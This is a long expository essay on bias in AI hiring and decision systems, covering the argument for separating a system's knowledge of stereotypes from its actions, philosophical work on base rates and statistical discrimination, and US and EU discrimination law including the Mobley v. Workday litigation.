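One advantage of machines is that their decisions are easier to test for discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it is very hard to prove that a person has discriminated. An employer accused of it may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. With an algorithm, an investigator can change the applicant's sex, run the decision again and see whether the result changes. The investigator can also examine the data and the outcome that the designers told the algorithm to predict.

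Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading the code of such a program won't reveal what it will do, so investigators have to run it. To do that, they need access to the program and its training data, and the company must have kept both. The researchers warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

They also argue that well-designed algorithms could reduce discrimination. In a study of decisions in New York about whom to jail before trial, an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. In principle, the city could have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine out of ten inmates, would have benefited most. This reduction is an estimate, and it would happen only if courts used the predictions to jail fewer people.

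The argument is strongest for programs built to make one decision, with a defined target and a known set of past cases. A general-purpose language model learned to predict words, so its original training target is little help in predicting how it will judge a job applicant, and its developer may not disclose the text it learned from. Rerunning the decision still works as a test, but it usually doesn't show which association caused the result.

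### What would change if people took over

People who learn from an unfair record face the same difficulties as an AI system. Suppose an employer replaced a biased program with recruiters who had learned from the same personnel files. The recruiters would see the same low ratings for the same group and have no more information about whether the ratings were fair. They would still need to generalise from past employees to new ones, and some would rely on group averages or exaggerate them.

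But the recruiters would disagree with one another more than copies of a program do, so a rejected applicant would have a better chance elsewhere. The recruiters could also ask the managers who wrote the ratings how they arrived at them. The employer, however, could not repeat each decision with only the applicant's group changed, as it can with a program. The uniformity of the decisions, the choice of what to predict and the possibility of testing are specific to machines, and the people who build and buy the machines largely control all three.

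## The argument that a system may know a stereotype but should not act on it

Caliskan and colleagues don't think that developers should try to remove stereotypes from what a system learns. They recommend "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", meaning stated rules about what the system may do. Their reasons are spread over the 2017 paper, the earlier draft and Bryson's blog posts. Put together, they form an argument with five steps:

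1. A system that learns from a culture's records picks up falsehoods, truths and traces of past injustice.
2. It can't tell these apart from the records alone.
3. Societies decide through open argument that some regularities, including true ones, should no longer guide how people treat each other.
4. Deleting the associations would remove information that the system needs for legitimate tasks.
5. So a system that learns from a culture and then acts in it needs a separate rule, which people can state and change, about what may guide its actions.

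To "know" a stereotype here means only that the system contains the association and can use it when a task calls for it.

### Falsehoods, truths and injustice in the same records

The tests on word embeddings showed that only some learned associations reflect facts. The same embedding linked women with nursing, which matches the employment figures, and African-American names with unpleasant words, which no statistic could confirm.

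More data can sometimes show that a generalization is false, provided that the records of how people performed are fair, but it can't show that a true one is unjust. Suppose few engineers in a country are women because its universities refused to admit women until recently. Every new survey will confirm that few engineers are women, but it won't show why, or whether an employer may hold that fact against an applicant.

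Language models have more information to draw on than embeddings did, because people have written about why universities excluded women and why that was wrong. The second step of the argument is therefore too strong when applied to language models. However, people have also written in defence of the exclusion, and a model that learns to predict text has to predict both views, so somebody still has to decide which one should guide what the model does.

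### Rules that people agree on

Bryson gives the example of women's careers. A learner that relied only on the past would have kept expecting women to stay at home. People let women have careers "by explicit negotiation", in which they could consider what would be best for everyone.

She suggests that human memory has two parts that make this possible. Implicit memory picks up regularities without our noticing, and these give us enough understanding of the world to talk and reason about it. Explicit memory holds what we can consciously state, and we use it to negotiate new rules. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues add that people can learn an explicit rule, such as "prejudice is bad", from hearing it once. They think an AI system may need something similar, which developers could train or program to keep it from expressing prejudice.

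Bryson's everyday example is the phone keyboard, which suggests the next word using statistics about which words people tend to write after one another. It never helps complete certain words, even though people write them, because a wrong guess would be offensive. Developers programmed this exception separately. The keyboard follows cultural precedent except where a rule of politeness overrides it.

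Some evidence suggests that people's stated judgements and their associations follow different principles. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* reports experiments on gender stereotypes in which participants explicitly judged two people alike until they learned facts about them, and then judged them by those facts. Their implicit beliefs matched the stereotype throughout, even when the facts contradicted it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Lee, in which people's IAT scores did not predict how well they cooperated in a laboratory. That result is weaker support, because an individual IAT score is too imprecise to predict much even if associations did affect behaviour.

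The keyboard is an unusually easy case because its developers can list the forbidden words. A hiring program outputs a score or a rejection, and most rejections are unobjectionable. A rejection is prejudiced because of the association behind it, which isn't visible in the output. A rule for such a program therefore has to restrict either what the program uses or how its decisions differ between groups. Caliskan and colleagues mention research on the second kind of rule, which expresses non-discrimination as mathematical conditions that a program must meet. But under their own definition, a gap between groups doesn't prove prejudice, so a rule that limits gaps will also forbid some decisions that don't rest on a stereotype.

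### Awareness and blindness

The draft was partly a response to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had proposed "debiasing" word embeddings by removing their gender stereotypes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe AI as perception followed by action. Debiasing changes how the system perceives the world, but the harm comes from how it acts. They call debiasing "fairness through blindness" and argue that awareness is better.

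Their main example compares two tasks. An association between women and nursing is harmful in a program that judges job applicants, but useful in one that analyses historical job advertisements to work out whether more men or women did each job. A single embedding may serve both tasks, and no version of it is right for both, so the rule has to depend on the task. They conclude that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought".

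Knowing a stereotype is also useful for recognising harm. Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, imagines an employer who turns down a candidate because of a racial or gender stereotype. Someone who had forgotten the stereotype could not identify what the employer did wrong. For the same reason, a program that screens job advertisements or reference letters for sexism has to contain the associations it is looking for.

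These examples are convincing for a system with many uses, such as a language model. They matter less for a program that only scores résumés, because it will never have to analyse old advertisements. Hiding applicants' sex from such a program would do little harm, but it might not work, since other features of a résumé can act as proxies for sex. The developers would also need to know applicants' sex to check whether it had worked.

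Caliskan-Islam and colleagues aren't entirely consistent on this point. They also advise developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible, which is a mild form of blindness. Developers can combine the two approaches, but those who follow this advice accept that losing some information is worthwhile.

### Can one network keep knowledge and action apart?

Caliskan and colleagues suggested modular systems, in which one part learns statistical regularities and people give another part explicit rules of conduct. A phone keyboard can have a similar design, with one component that predicts words and another that blocks some of them. In their draft, they concede that the idea is not straightforward to formulate as an algorithm and would need long-term research.

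In most current language models, the same internal numbers store the association between women and nursing and produce decisions about nurses. Post-training adjusts those numbers rather than adding a separate component that anyone could read or replace. Developers can put a rule in the prompt instead, but the same network then has to apply it.

The experiments described earlier show both success and failure. Gemini 3.6 Flash had strong associations with Chilean surnames but hardly acted on them. In the dialect experiments, GPT-3.5 applied the norm it had learned from human feedback when race was explicit, but not when race was only implied.

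Developers can also place the rule outside the model, for instance by removing names before the model reads an application, or by using ordinary software to compare its decisions across groups. This comes closer to the original proposal. If neither approach works for a particular system, the argument still implies that the system should not make that decision.

### The case for using true generalisations

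Few people would defend acting on a false stereotype. The third step of the argument is harder to accept when the generalisation is true, because ignoring it makes decisions less accurate.

In a 2003 book, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended the use of group generalisations in some law and public policy. He pointed out that judging people "as individuals" also depends on generalising. An employer who values a degree does so because people with it have usually done well, though some will do badly. *Differences that make a difference* similarly calls profiling a universal feature of human thinking. If all judgements involve generalising, anyone who objects to judging people by race or sex has to explain what is different about those generalisations.

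Gendler (2011) explains in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* what people lose by ignoring base rates, which are the frequencies of a trait in a population. Her first example comes from a training text for CIA analysts. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked his plane. He identifies fighters correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. So the chance that the attacker was Cambodian is 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. Most people who ignore the base rate put it far higher.

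In her second example, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. The woman's assumption was offensive, but Gendler writes that she was taking account of the base rate, as the CIA advises.

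Gendler concludes that people in a racially divided society apparently can't be both rational and fair. They can ignore base rates about racial groups and lose information, or learn them and then work to suppress the resulting associations. As evidence that this takes effort, she cites experiments by Jennifer Richeson in which white students who had talked to a Black experimenter did worse on a test of mental control than those who had talked to a white one. The effect was larger in students whose scores on the Implicit Association Test showed more bias.

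The Franklin example is less of a dilemma than it seems. Franklin was wearing a suit, and he told the woman that all of the attendants wore uniforms. The relevant base rate was the share of Black men in the club without uniforms who were attendants, which was presumably close to zero. Paying attention to his clothes would have made the woman both more accurate and more polite. A more specific fact about a person often makes the group average irrelevant, but not always, so the general problem remains.

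### Keeping knowledge out of the wrong decisions

Madva thinks Gendler overlooked a third option, which is for people to keep what they know about stereotypes but make it less likely to come to mind when it is irrelevant. One method is to form a plan that links a situation to a response. In a computer task where people had to "shoot" only those holding guns, many participants were quicker to shoot unarmed Black people than unarmed white people. The bias was significantly smaller among participants who had first formed the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!" The plan directed their attention to the gun without requiring them to forget anything about race.

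*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) also argues that people can avoid the costs Gendler describes by arranging their surroundings so that the biased information isn't activated. Both replies resemble what Caliskan-Islam and colleagues propose for machines, since the knowledge stays and something else determines when it is used. The mental effort in Richeson's experiments has no obvious equivalent in a program, so the loss of information is the part of Gendler's dilemma that matters for machines.

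Madva also doubts that people who set aside a base rate are always irrational. Gendler discusses an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which an executive had to set home insurance prices in six towns. In three of them, fire or burglary damaged 10 percent of houses a year, and in the other three less than 1 percent. Participants who knew only this tended to favour higher prices in the riskier towns. When they also learned that 85 percent of residents in the riskier towns were Black and 85 percent in the safer towns were white, many insisted on equal prices, especially political liberals.

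Gendler calls this self-censorship. Madva replies that the experimenters never told participants to maximise profit. Once the experimenters mentioned race, participants may have thought the task was to avoid adding to an injustice. Liberal participants did not dispute the statistics and gave moral reasons for equal prices. They knew the base rate and chose not to act on it, which is the right response according to the separation argument.

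The insurance case also differs from stereotyping. The executive already had the damage rate for each town, so race added nothing to the prediction. Higher prices would have burdened Black residents without being based on any belief about them. A rule against acting on stereotypes would not settle whether the executive should charge those prices.

### Treating people as individuals

*Differences that make a difference* describes a well-qualified and ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. Employers who expect women to leave more often may still prefer a man. She could reasonably ask them not to judge her by her group.

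Eidelson argues in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that an employer can generalise and still treat a job applicant as an individual, provided the employer respects her as someone who shapes her own life. He adds in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) that a decision-maker must pay attention to relevant evidence of the choices by which a person has defined herself, such as the work she has sought out and the commitments she has kept. An employer who rejects her because of how women behave on average, without looking at that evidence, fails to treat her as an individual.

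But Eidelson argues that respect never requires anyone to exclude true and relevant facts, including facts about race. In a society with racial bias, respect may even require attention to race, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the unfair recommendation letters. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that statistical discrimination is not wrong in itself.

This account offers only limited support for the separation argument. Its objection applies to a program that scores applicants by sex alone, but not to one that combines a true group average with a full record of what each applicant has done. The economists' formula for predicting skill from a test score and a group average could meet this standard. If acting on the average is still wrong, there must be another reason. Eidelson allows that one reason may be social, since a society can come to see racial distinctions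 as disrespectful, and this may justify limiting them even though they aren't disrespectful in themselves.

### Mistakes that fall on the same people

Some philosophers argue that moral considerations affect how much evidence a person needs before believing something, a view called moral encroachment. Rima Basu defends a version of it in *Moral Encroachment And Doxastic Wronging*, arguing that evidence alone does not settle what someone should believe. On this view, the woman in the Cosmos Club needed better evidence than a base rate because of what her mistake would do to Franklin.

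In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger develops a related account of when a person may accept a claim, which means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. On this account, a person may accept a claim on the basis of probabilities only if being certain of it would not change what it is best to do.

Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that there is a 95 percent chance that a man is an attendant. Getting the coat sooner is worth 1 point, insulting a guest costs 10 points, and waiting for someone in uniform is worth 0. The expected value of handing the man the ticket is:

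0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

That is better than waiting, and it would also be better if the woman were certain, so she may take it for granted that he is an attendant. If the insult costs 50 points, the calculation changes:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

It is now best to wait, although handing over the ticket would still be best if the claim were certain. The woman may not take the claim for granted, even though its probability is the same.

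Bolinger accepts that one such mistake does fairly little harm. But many people use race to infer low status, so the same individuals suffer the mistake repeatedly. Each mistake adds to a pattern that limits their opportunities, and anyone who knows this has a stronger reason not to contribute.

In one of Bolinger's examples, which doesn't involve race, the Blue Bus Company owns 90 percent of the buses in a town, and an unidentified bus injures someone. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on that figure alone, yet acceptable to do so on the word of a witness who is right only 80 percent of the time. Bolinger argues that if courts relied on ownership figures, the Blue Bus Company would have to pay for every crash for which there was no better evidence, including those its competitor caused, whereas mistaken witnesses would not always blame the same company.

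If a hiring program lowers the score of everyone in a group because the group's average really is lower, its errors fall on the group's most capable members every time they apply. A less accurate program that made its errors at random might do less harm to each person it misjudged. The pattern gets worse when many employers use the same program, even if none of them intends it. The program may produce only a score, not a conclusion about the applicant, but an employer who rejects everyone below a cutoff treats a low score as a settled conclusion.

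Bolinger's account also explains why the task matters. In another version of the Cosmos Club story, a guest walks towards a man who looks like an attendant, knowing that she will see whether he has a nameplate before she speaks to him. She does nothing wrong, because she would discover any mistake before it affected him. By the same reasoning, an analyst may use gender associations to estimate who worked in a trade a century ago, because nobody would lose a job if the estimate were wrong.

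The principle doesn't always count against generalising. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* identifies racial generalisations that seem easier to justify when the moral stakes are high. For example, a school might offer extra help to pupils from a group that has often lacked it. Missing a child who needs the help may be worse than offering it to one who doesn't. *Racial profiling* goes further and defends the use of race in police tactics under certain conditions, though it says that no unqualified answer to the question is defensible. These cases suggest that the rule should depend on whom a mistake would harm, as well as on which group the generalisation concerns.

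### True in one place and misleading in another

A generalisation can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the next case. In *Beyond accuracy*, the philosopher Jessie Munton distinguishes the accuracy of a statistic from its projectability, which is how far one may extend it to unobserved cases. People who learn a true statistic also tend to make assumptions about the circumstances in which it would hold, and these assumptions can be wrong.

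Women might resign from a firm twice as often as men because it offers no parental leave. That figure would be accurate, but someone who concluded from it that women are less committed to their work would wrongly expect the same difference at a firm with generous leave. They would also overlook that the first firm could reduce the difference by offering leave.

A program trained on the first firm's records could make the same mistake if another employer bought it. The records show how often women resigned, but not under what conditions they would have stayed. Tests on more records from the first firm would not reveal the problem. A rule against using the association would make the program's predictions for the second firm more accurate, so the separation argument doesn't require sacrificing accuracy here.

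### Medicine and the cost in accuracy

In medicine, ignoring group differences can harm the patient. Puddifoot (2019) discusses the dilemma for health professionals. If they treat all patients alike, their judgements may not reflect how traits are distributed in the population.

Suppose a disease affects 4 percent of one group and 0.4 percent of another. A test detects 90 percent of cases and gives a false positive to 5 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people from the first group, 360 sick people and 480 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result means a 43 percent chance of disease. Among 10,000 from the second group, 36 sick people and 498 healthy ones test positive, so the chance is 7 percent. A doctor who used the same figure for everyone would reassure some patients who need treatment, or treat many who don't.

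The separation argument doesn't forbid the use of group information in every task, so it can allow a doctor to use it. The doctor uses the information to help the patient it concerns, and a further test can correct a mistake. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a group average does so for their own benefit, and the applicant rarely gets a second test. But a doctor can also misuse a group average, for example by taking a woman's pain less seriously because women supposedly complain more. So a rule for medicine would have to distinguish between evidence about disease and beliefs about how truthful or deserving patients are.

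Some loss of accuracy will remain in other fields. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept this. They give the example of university admissions, where people can decide how far fairness should override the usual aim of predicting well, and say that people can make this decision sensibly only in a particular context. The loss may also be smaller than it looks. If the records contain unfair ratings, some of the lost accuracy is in predicting how unfair managers would rate someone.

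### Who writes the rule?

Psychologists had found with the IAT that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say in their draft that word embeddings contain the same association. They ask whether this is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. The difficulty is clearer in the 2017 paper, which found that words for mental illness were closer to words such as "temporary" than words for physical illness were. Some people might find this dismissive, as though depression were not a serious disease, while others might find it hopeful.

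Bryson asked in a 2016 blog post, "Do we want new norms set now by technology companies?" Language has always changed through fashion and necessity, and sometimes through the deliberate influence of editors, textbook publishers or bodies such as the Académie française. If AI systems wrote in a way that no human culture does, people might pick up the change without noticing. Bryson and her colleagues preferred to give people measurements of the biases in their culture so that they could change it deliberately, rather than use AI as a source of what she called "injected subliminal cultural change".

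Her objection was to debiasing, but it also applies to rules about behaviour, because somebody has to write them. For language models, the rules are written mostly by the developers, who choose the examples and the raters for post-training. People in different countries use the same model but may disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype.

Some cases are clear even though people disagree about others. Schmidt's example of a sexist job-recommendation engine is a clear one. Harder cases include mental illness, where people disagree about whether an association is harmful, and medicine, where the same information can help or harm.

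A separate rule does have an advantage over an altered embedding, because people can read the rule, object to it and change it when their views change. If an embedding's creators deleted the wrong associations, someone would have to rebuild it. Narayanan, the third of the researchers, said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that we should "treat biases as part of the language" and establish explicitly what is acceptable. A rule has this advantage only if the developer publishes it and the system follows it. Companies also can't freely choose the rule for decisions such as hiring, because legislatures have already decided some of what an employer may take into account.

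## What discrimination law allows a system to act on

Courts were ruling on the use of accurate group averages decades before anyone trained a hiring model. Two well-known cases concerned pensions and insurance, where statistics about men and women are unusually reliable. In both, the judges ruled against charging individuals according to the average for their sex.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

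Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. An employer who turns women away out of concern for their safety can still be liable, because disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. Other statutes protect people with disabilities and workers aged 40 or over.

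An employer can also break the law with a rule that mentions no group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Far fewer Black applicants than white ones met these requirements, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, and in 1991 Congress wrote the principle, called disparate impact, into Title VII. The applicant must first show a substantial gap between groups, and the four-fifths rule is a common rough test for one. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying an equally useful practice that would produce a smaller gap and that the employer refuses to adopt.

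European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The German retailer Bilka paid a company pension to part-time staff only if they had worked full time for 15 years. Karin Weber von Hartz, a part-timer, argued that this disadvantaged women because they were more likely than men to work part time. In 1986 the European Court of Justice used the case to set out when an employer can justify such a rule.

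A decision that Caliskan and colleagues would call prejudiced will often be disparate treatment. Disparate impact covers more, because a rule can exclude one group more than another even if no person or program relied on a stereotype.

### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power deducted 15 percent more for pensions from women's pay than from the pay of men in similar positions, so a woman took home less than a man with the same salary. It charged women more because they live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer, as Grubbs (1978) explains in *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy*. Marie Manhart, an employee, challenged the higher deductions under Title VII.

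In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that made women contribute more than men because women as a class live longer. The Court accepted that they do. But Title VII protects individuals, and many of the women who paid the higher rate would die sooner than the average man. The majority held that even a true generalisation about a group doesn't justify treating a member worse if it doesn't apply to her. It forbade the higher contributions but didn't make the department refund those that women had already paid.

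The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Justice Stevens replied for the majority that insurance always makes some people subsidise others, as when healthy employees help pay for the medical care of sick ones. He added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races. If accuracy were a defence, an employer could also set contributions by race.

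Chief Justice Burger gave the best argument on the other side. An employer who believes that women are too weak for heavy work can test the woman who applies, but nobody can test how long a 30-year-old will live. Burger thought that employers should be free to use reliable group figures when individual ones are impossible to get. That rule would have saved the pension plan, but it gives little help to an employer who rejects an applicant because of a group average, since a work sample or a trial period can usually reveal something about the applicant's own ability.

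Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the Court ruled that an employer could not avoid Title VII by having another company apply the average (Education Week's *The Court's Decision* (1983) reprints the text). Arizona offered its employees a retirement plan with a choice of private companies. According to *Equality in Pension Plans*, a law journal article, all insurers in the state calculated monthly payments from separate life tables for men and women, so women received less per month. The Court ruled against the smaller payments.

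### Insurance premiums in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states make exceptions only where sex was a determining factor in the risk, based on "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data". Belgium made one for life insurance. The consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it, and the Belgian constitutional court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

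The Council, which represents the member states' governments, argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations if their risks differed. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Test-Achats* (2011). The directive's purpose was to give men and women the same premiums and benefits, so its drafters had already treated their situations as comparable. An exception with no time limit worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

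Accurate data couldn't justify the exception, because the exception already required it. The Court's reasoning was narrower than the Supreme Court's in *Manhart*. The Court relied on what the EU's legislators had set out to do and accepted that they could introduce equal premiums gradually. It didn't dispute the actuarial evidence for the price differences. The insurers' federation complained that the differences rested on solid evidence and warned that prices could rise for several groups, as JURIST reported in *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011).

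The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) draw almost the same distinction as the argument about AI, between knowing an average and acting on it. Insurers may still collect information on customers' sex and use it to calculate their reserves and monitor their overall mix of customers, but they may not use it to set different premiums or benefits for individual customers. The separation is incomplete, because insurers may also aim their advertising at men or women and so influence who applies.

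### Averages that the law permits

The same guidelines allow insurers to keep using age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in this context. They also leave in place an exception that lets occupational pension schemes pay men and women different benefits if actuarial calculations justify it. The US Supreme Court had forbidden employers to do nearly the same thing in *Norris*, though it accepted the same statistic about how long women live.

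US courts have also allowed some decisions based on age. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made state police officers retire at 50, although the officer who sued was in good health. The state argued that physical ability declines with age on average. The Court didn't give age the special constitutional protection it gives race, so a rough generalisation was enough to justify the law.

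Whether the law permits a system to act on group averages depends on the group, the kind of decision and what the legislature has chosen to protect, rather than on how accurate the averages are. Caliskan and colleagues expected a society to settle such questions in roughly this way.

### A model that never sees race or sex

Leaving race out of a model's input will usually protect an employer from a claim of disparate treatment, unless somebody chose a stand-in for race. Pensionable age was an obvious stand-in for sex in Eastleigh, an English town that let pensioners swim free when women reached pensionable age at 60 and men at 65. Mr James had to pay while his wife did not. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that this was direct discrimination by sex, despite the council's kind motive, because pensionable age was defined by sex.

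A learned proxy, such as the word "executed" in Amazon's résumé models, is rarely that exact. The European Commission's test for insurance is whether a factor linked to sex is a true risk factor in its own right. An insurer could charge more for a powerful car even if most of its drivers were men, because the engine itself may affect the risk. By analogy, a hiring model could use "executed" if people who use the word do better work, but not if the word only helps predict which applicants are men. Nobody could realistically check this for every term in a model with 50,000 of them.

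A disparate impact claim avoids the problem by starting from the results. If the model recommends far fewer women, the employer has to show that the model's scores are related to the job. Many employers would struggle to do so. Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, had no information on how well people hired through pymetrics' games later performed.

However, this protection is for groups. A person rejected by every employer's software must still connect the rejections to race, sex, age or another protected characteristic to have a claim of this kind.

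### Adjusting outcomes by group

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden US employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This makes it legally risky for a developer to close a gap between groups by raising one group's scores.

New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. To justify its decision, the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact, which it didn't have.

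Courts have allowed some uses of group membership. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the US Supreme Court let a California county count a woman's sex as one factor in a promotion, under a flexible plan to improve the representation of women and minorities. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule that favoured women for promotion, provided that an individual man's circumstances could still decide the promotion in his favour.

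Some remedies that work in experiments could therefore be illegal in a US workplace. If an employer picked staff using a bonus for variety like the one in Wu and colleagues' hiring game, but applied it to ethnic groups instead of villages, the employer would be treating applicants differently by ethnicity. Kleinberg and colleagues' method for correcting unfair recommendation letters has the same problem because it uses each applicant's race.

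A company takes less legal risk if it uses data on race or sex to test a model and then changes the model for everyone, for example by dropping a question that has no bearing on the job. This resembles the European rule for insurers, because the company has the group figures but doesn't apply them to individuals. After *Ricci*, an opponent could still argue that a company that changes a model to help one group is treating people according to their group.

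### *Mobley v. Workday*

A major US test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

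Workday argued that the laws didn't apply to it because it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, which plays no part in choosing whom to hire even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. She wrote that exempting software that does play a part would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She cited *Manhart* for the principle that employers can't escape responsibility by delegating discrimination.

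Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of specific facts, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action on age. The question common to their claims is whether the system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty", as quoted in Fisher Phillips's *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*.

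Several rulings in 2026 let the case continue. In March, Lin held that the federal age law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held that it does not let applicants do so. In June, she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. According to Claims Journal, she also left in place a claim that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age question, according to Law360's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

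Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but it doesn't address the claim about employment gaps, because a program can count gaps against people without having any information about their health.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to block applicants from suing as a class and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse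 age because the data Workday had handed over contained no ages.

Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most applications fail at any employer. If a feature raised the rejection rate for older people from 90 to 95 percent, applicants would still describe the same outcome. But it does show that the plaintiffs still lack a comparison of rejection rates by age with and without the features.

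Because the applicants' ages are missing, nobody can easily check how the software affects older applicants, which is a practical weakness of blindness as a safeguard. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in June the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results. Lin is due to hear both November motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

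### Rules written for automated hiring

Lawsuits come after the harm, and applicants often don't know that software screened them. Several governments have therefore added duties that apply before or during a system's use.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an audit for age, the main issue in the Workday collective. Auditors may also use data combined from several employers, which can hide a gap at any one of them, much as the pooled pymetrics figures did. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills,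 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. A state audit in December 2025 criticised the law's enforcement.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

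On 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council brought in rules that apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Courts may consider whether a company tested for bias, which gives companies a reason to test. But a company that wants credit for its tests would generally have to disclose them, so it could no longer keep them privileged, as Workday has done with its own.

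Colorado's 2024 law would require employers that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, and HR Dive still reported that date in March. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must monitor the system and tell applicants that they are using it. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but discrimination law limits what employers may do with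 this information.

Under the Act, these duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The delay needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so when the duties bind employers depends on what they decided.

### US federal policy since 2025

In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported Mobley's case in court. It later deleted guidance on checking hiring software for disparate impact, which it had cited in that case. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December 2025,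 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The reason given in Trump's order is that employers who fear being sued over statistical gaps will start hiring by race to avoid such gaps. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, since New Haven discarded its exam largely because it feared such a suit. Critics reply that without disparate-impact liability, a rule that needlessly excludes a group is safe from challenge unless someone can prove intent. Learned systems strengthen the critics' case because a program can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. In *Mobley*, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

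An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as the 2026 rulings against Workday show. But they have to do it without the agency's help, which is a serious handicap when the evidence is inside a company's software.

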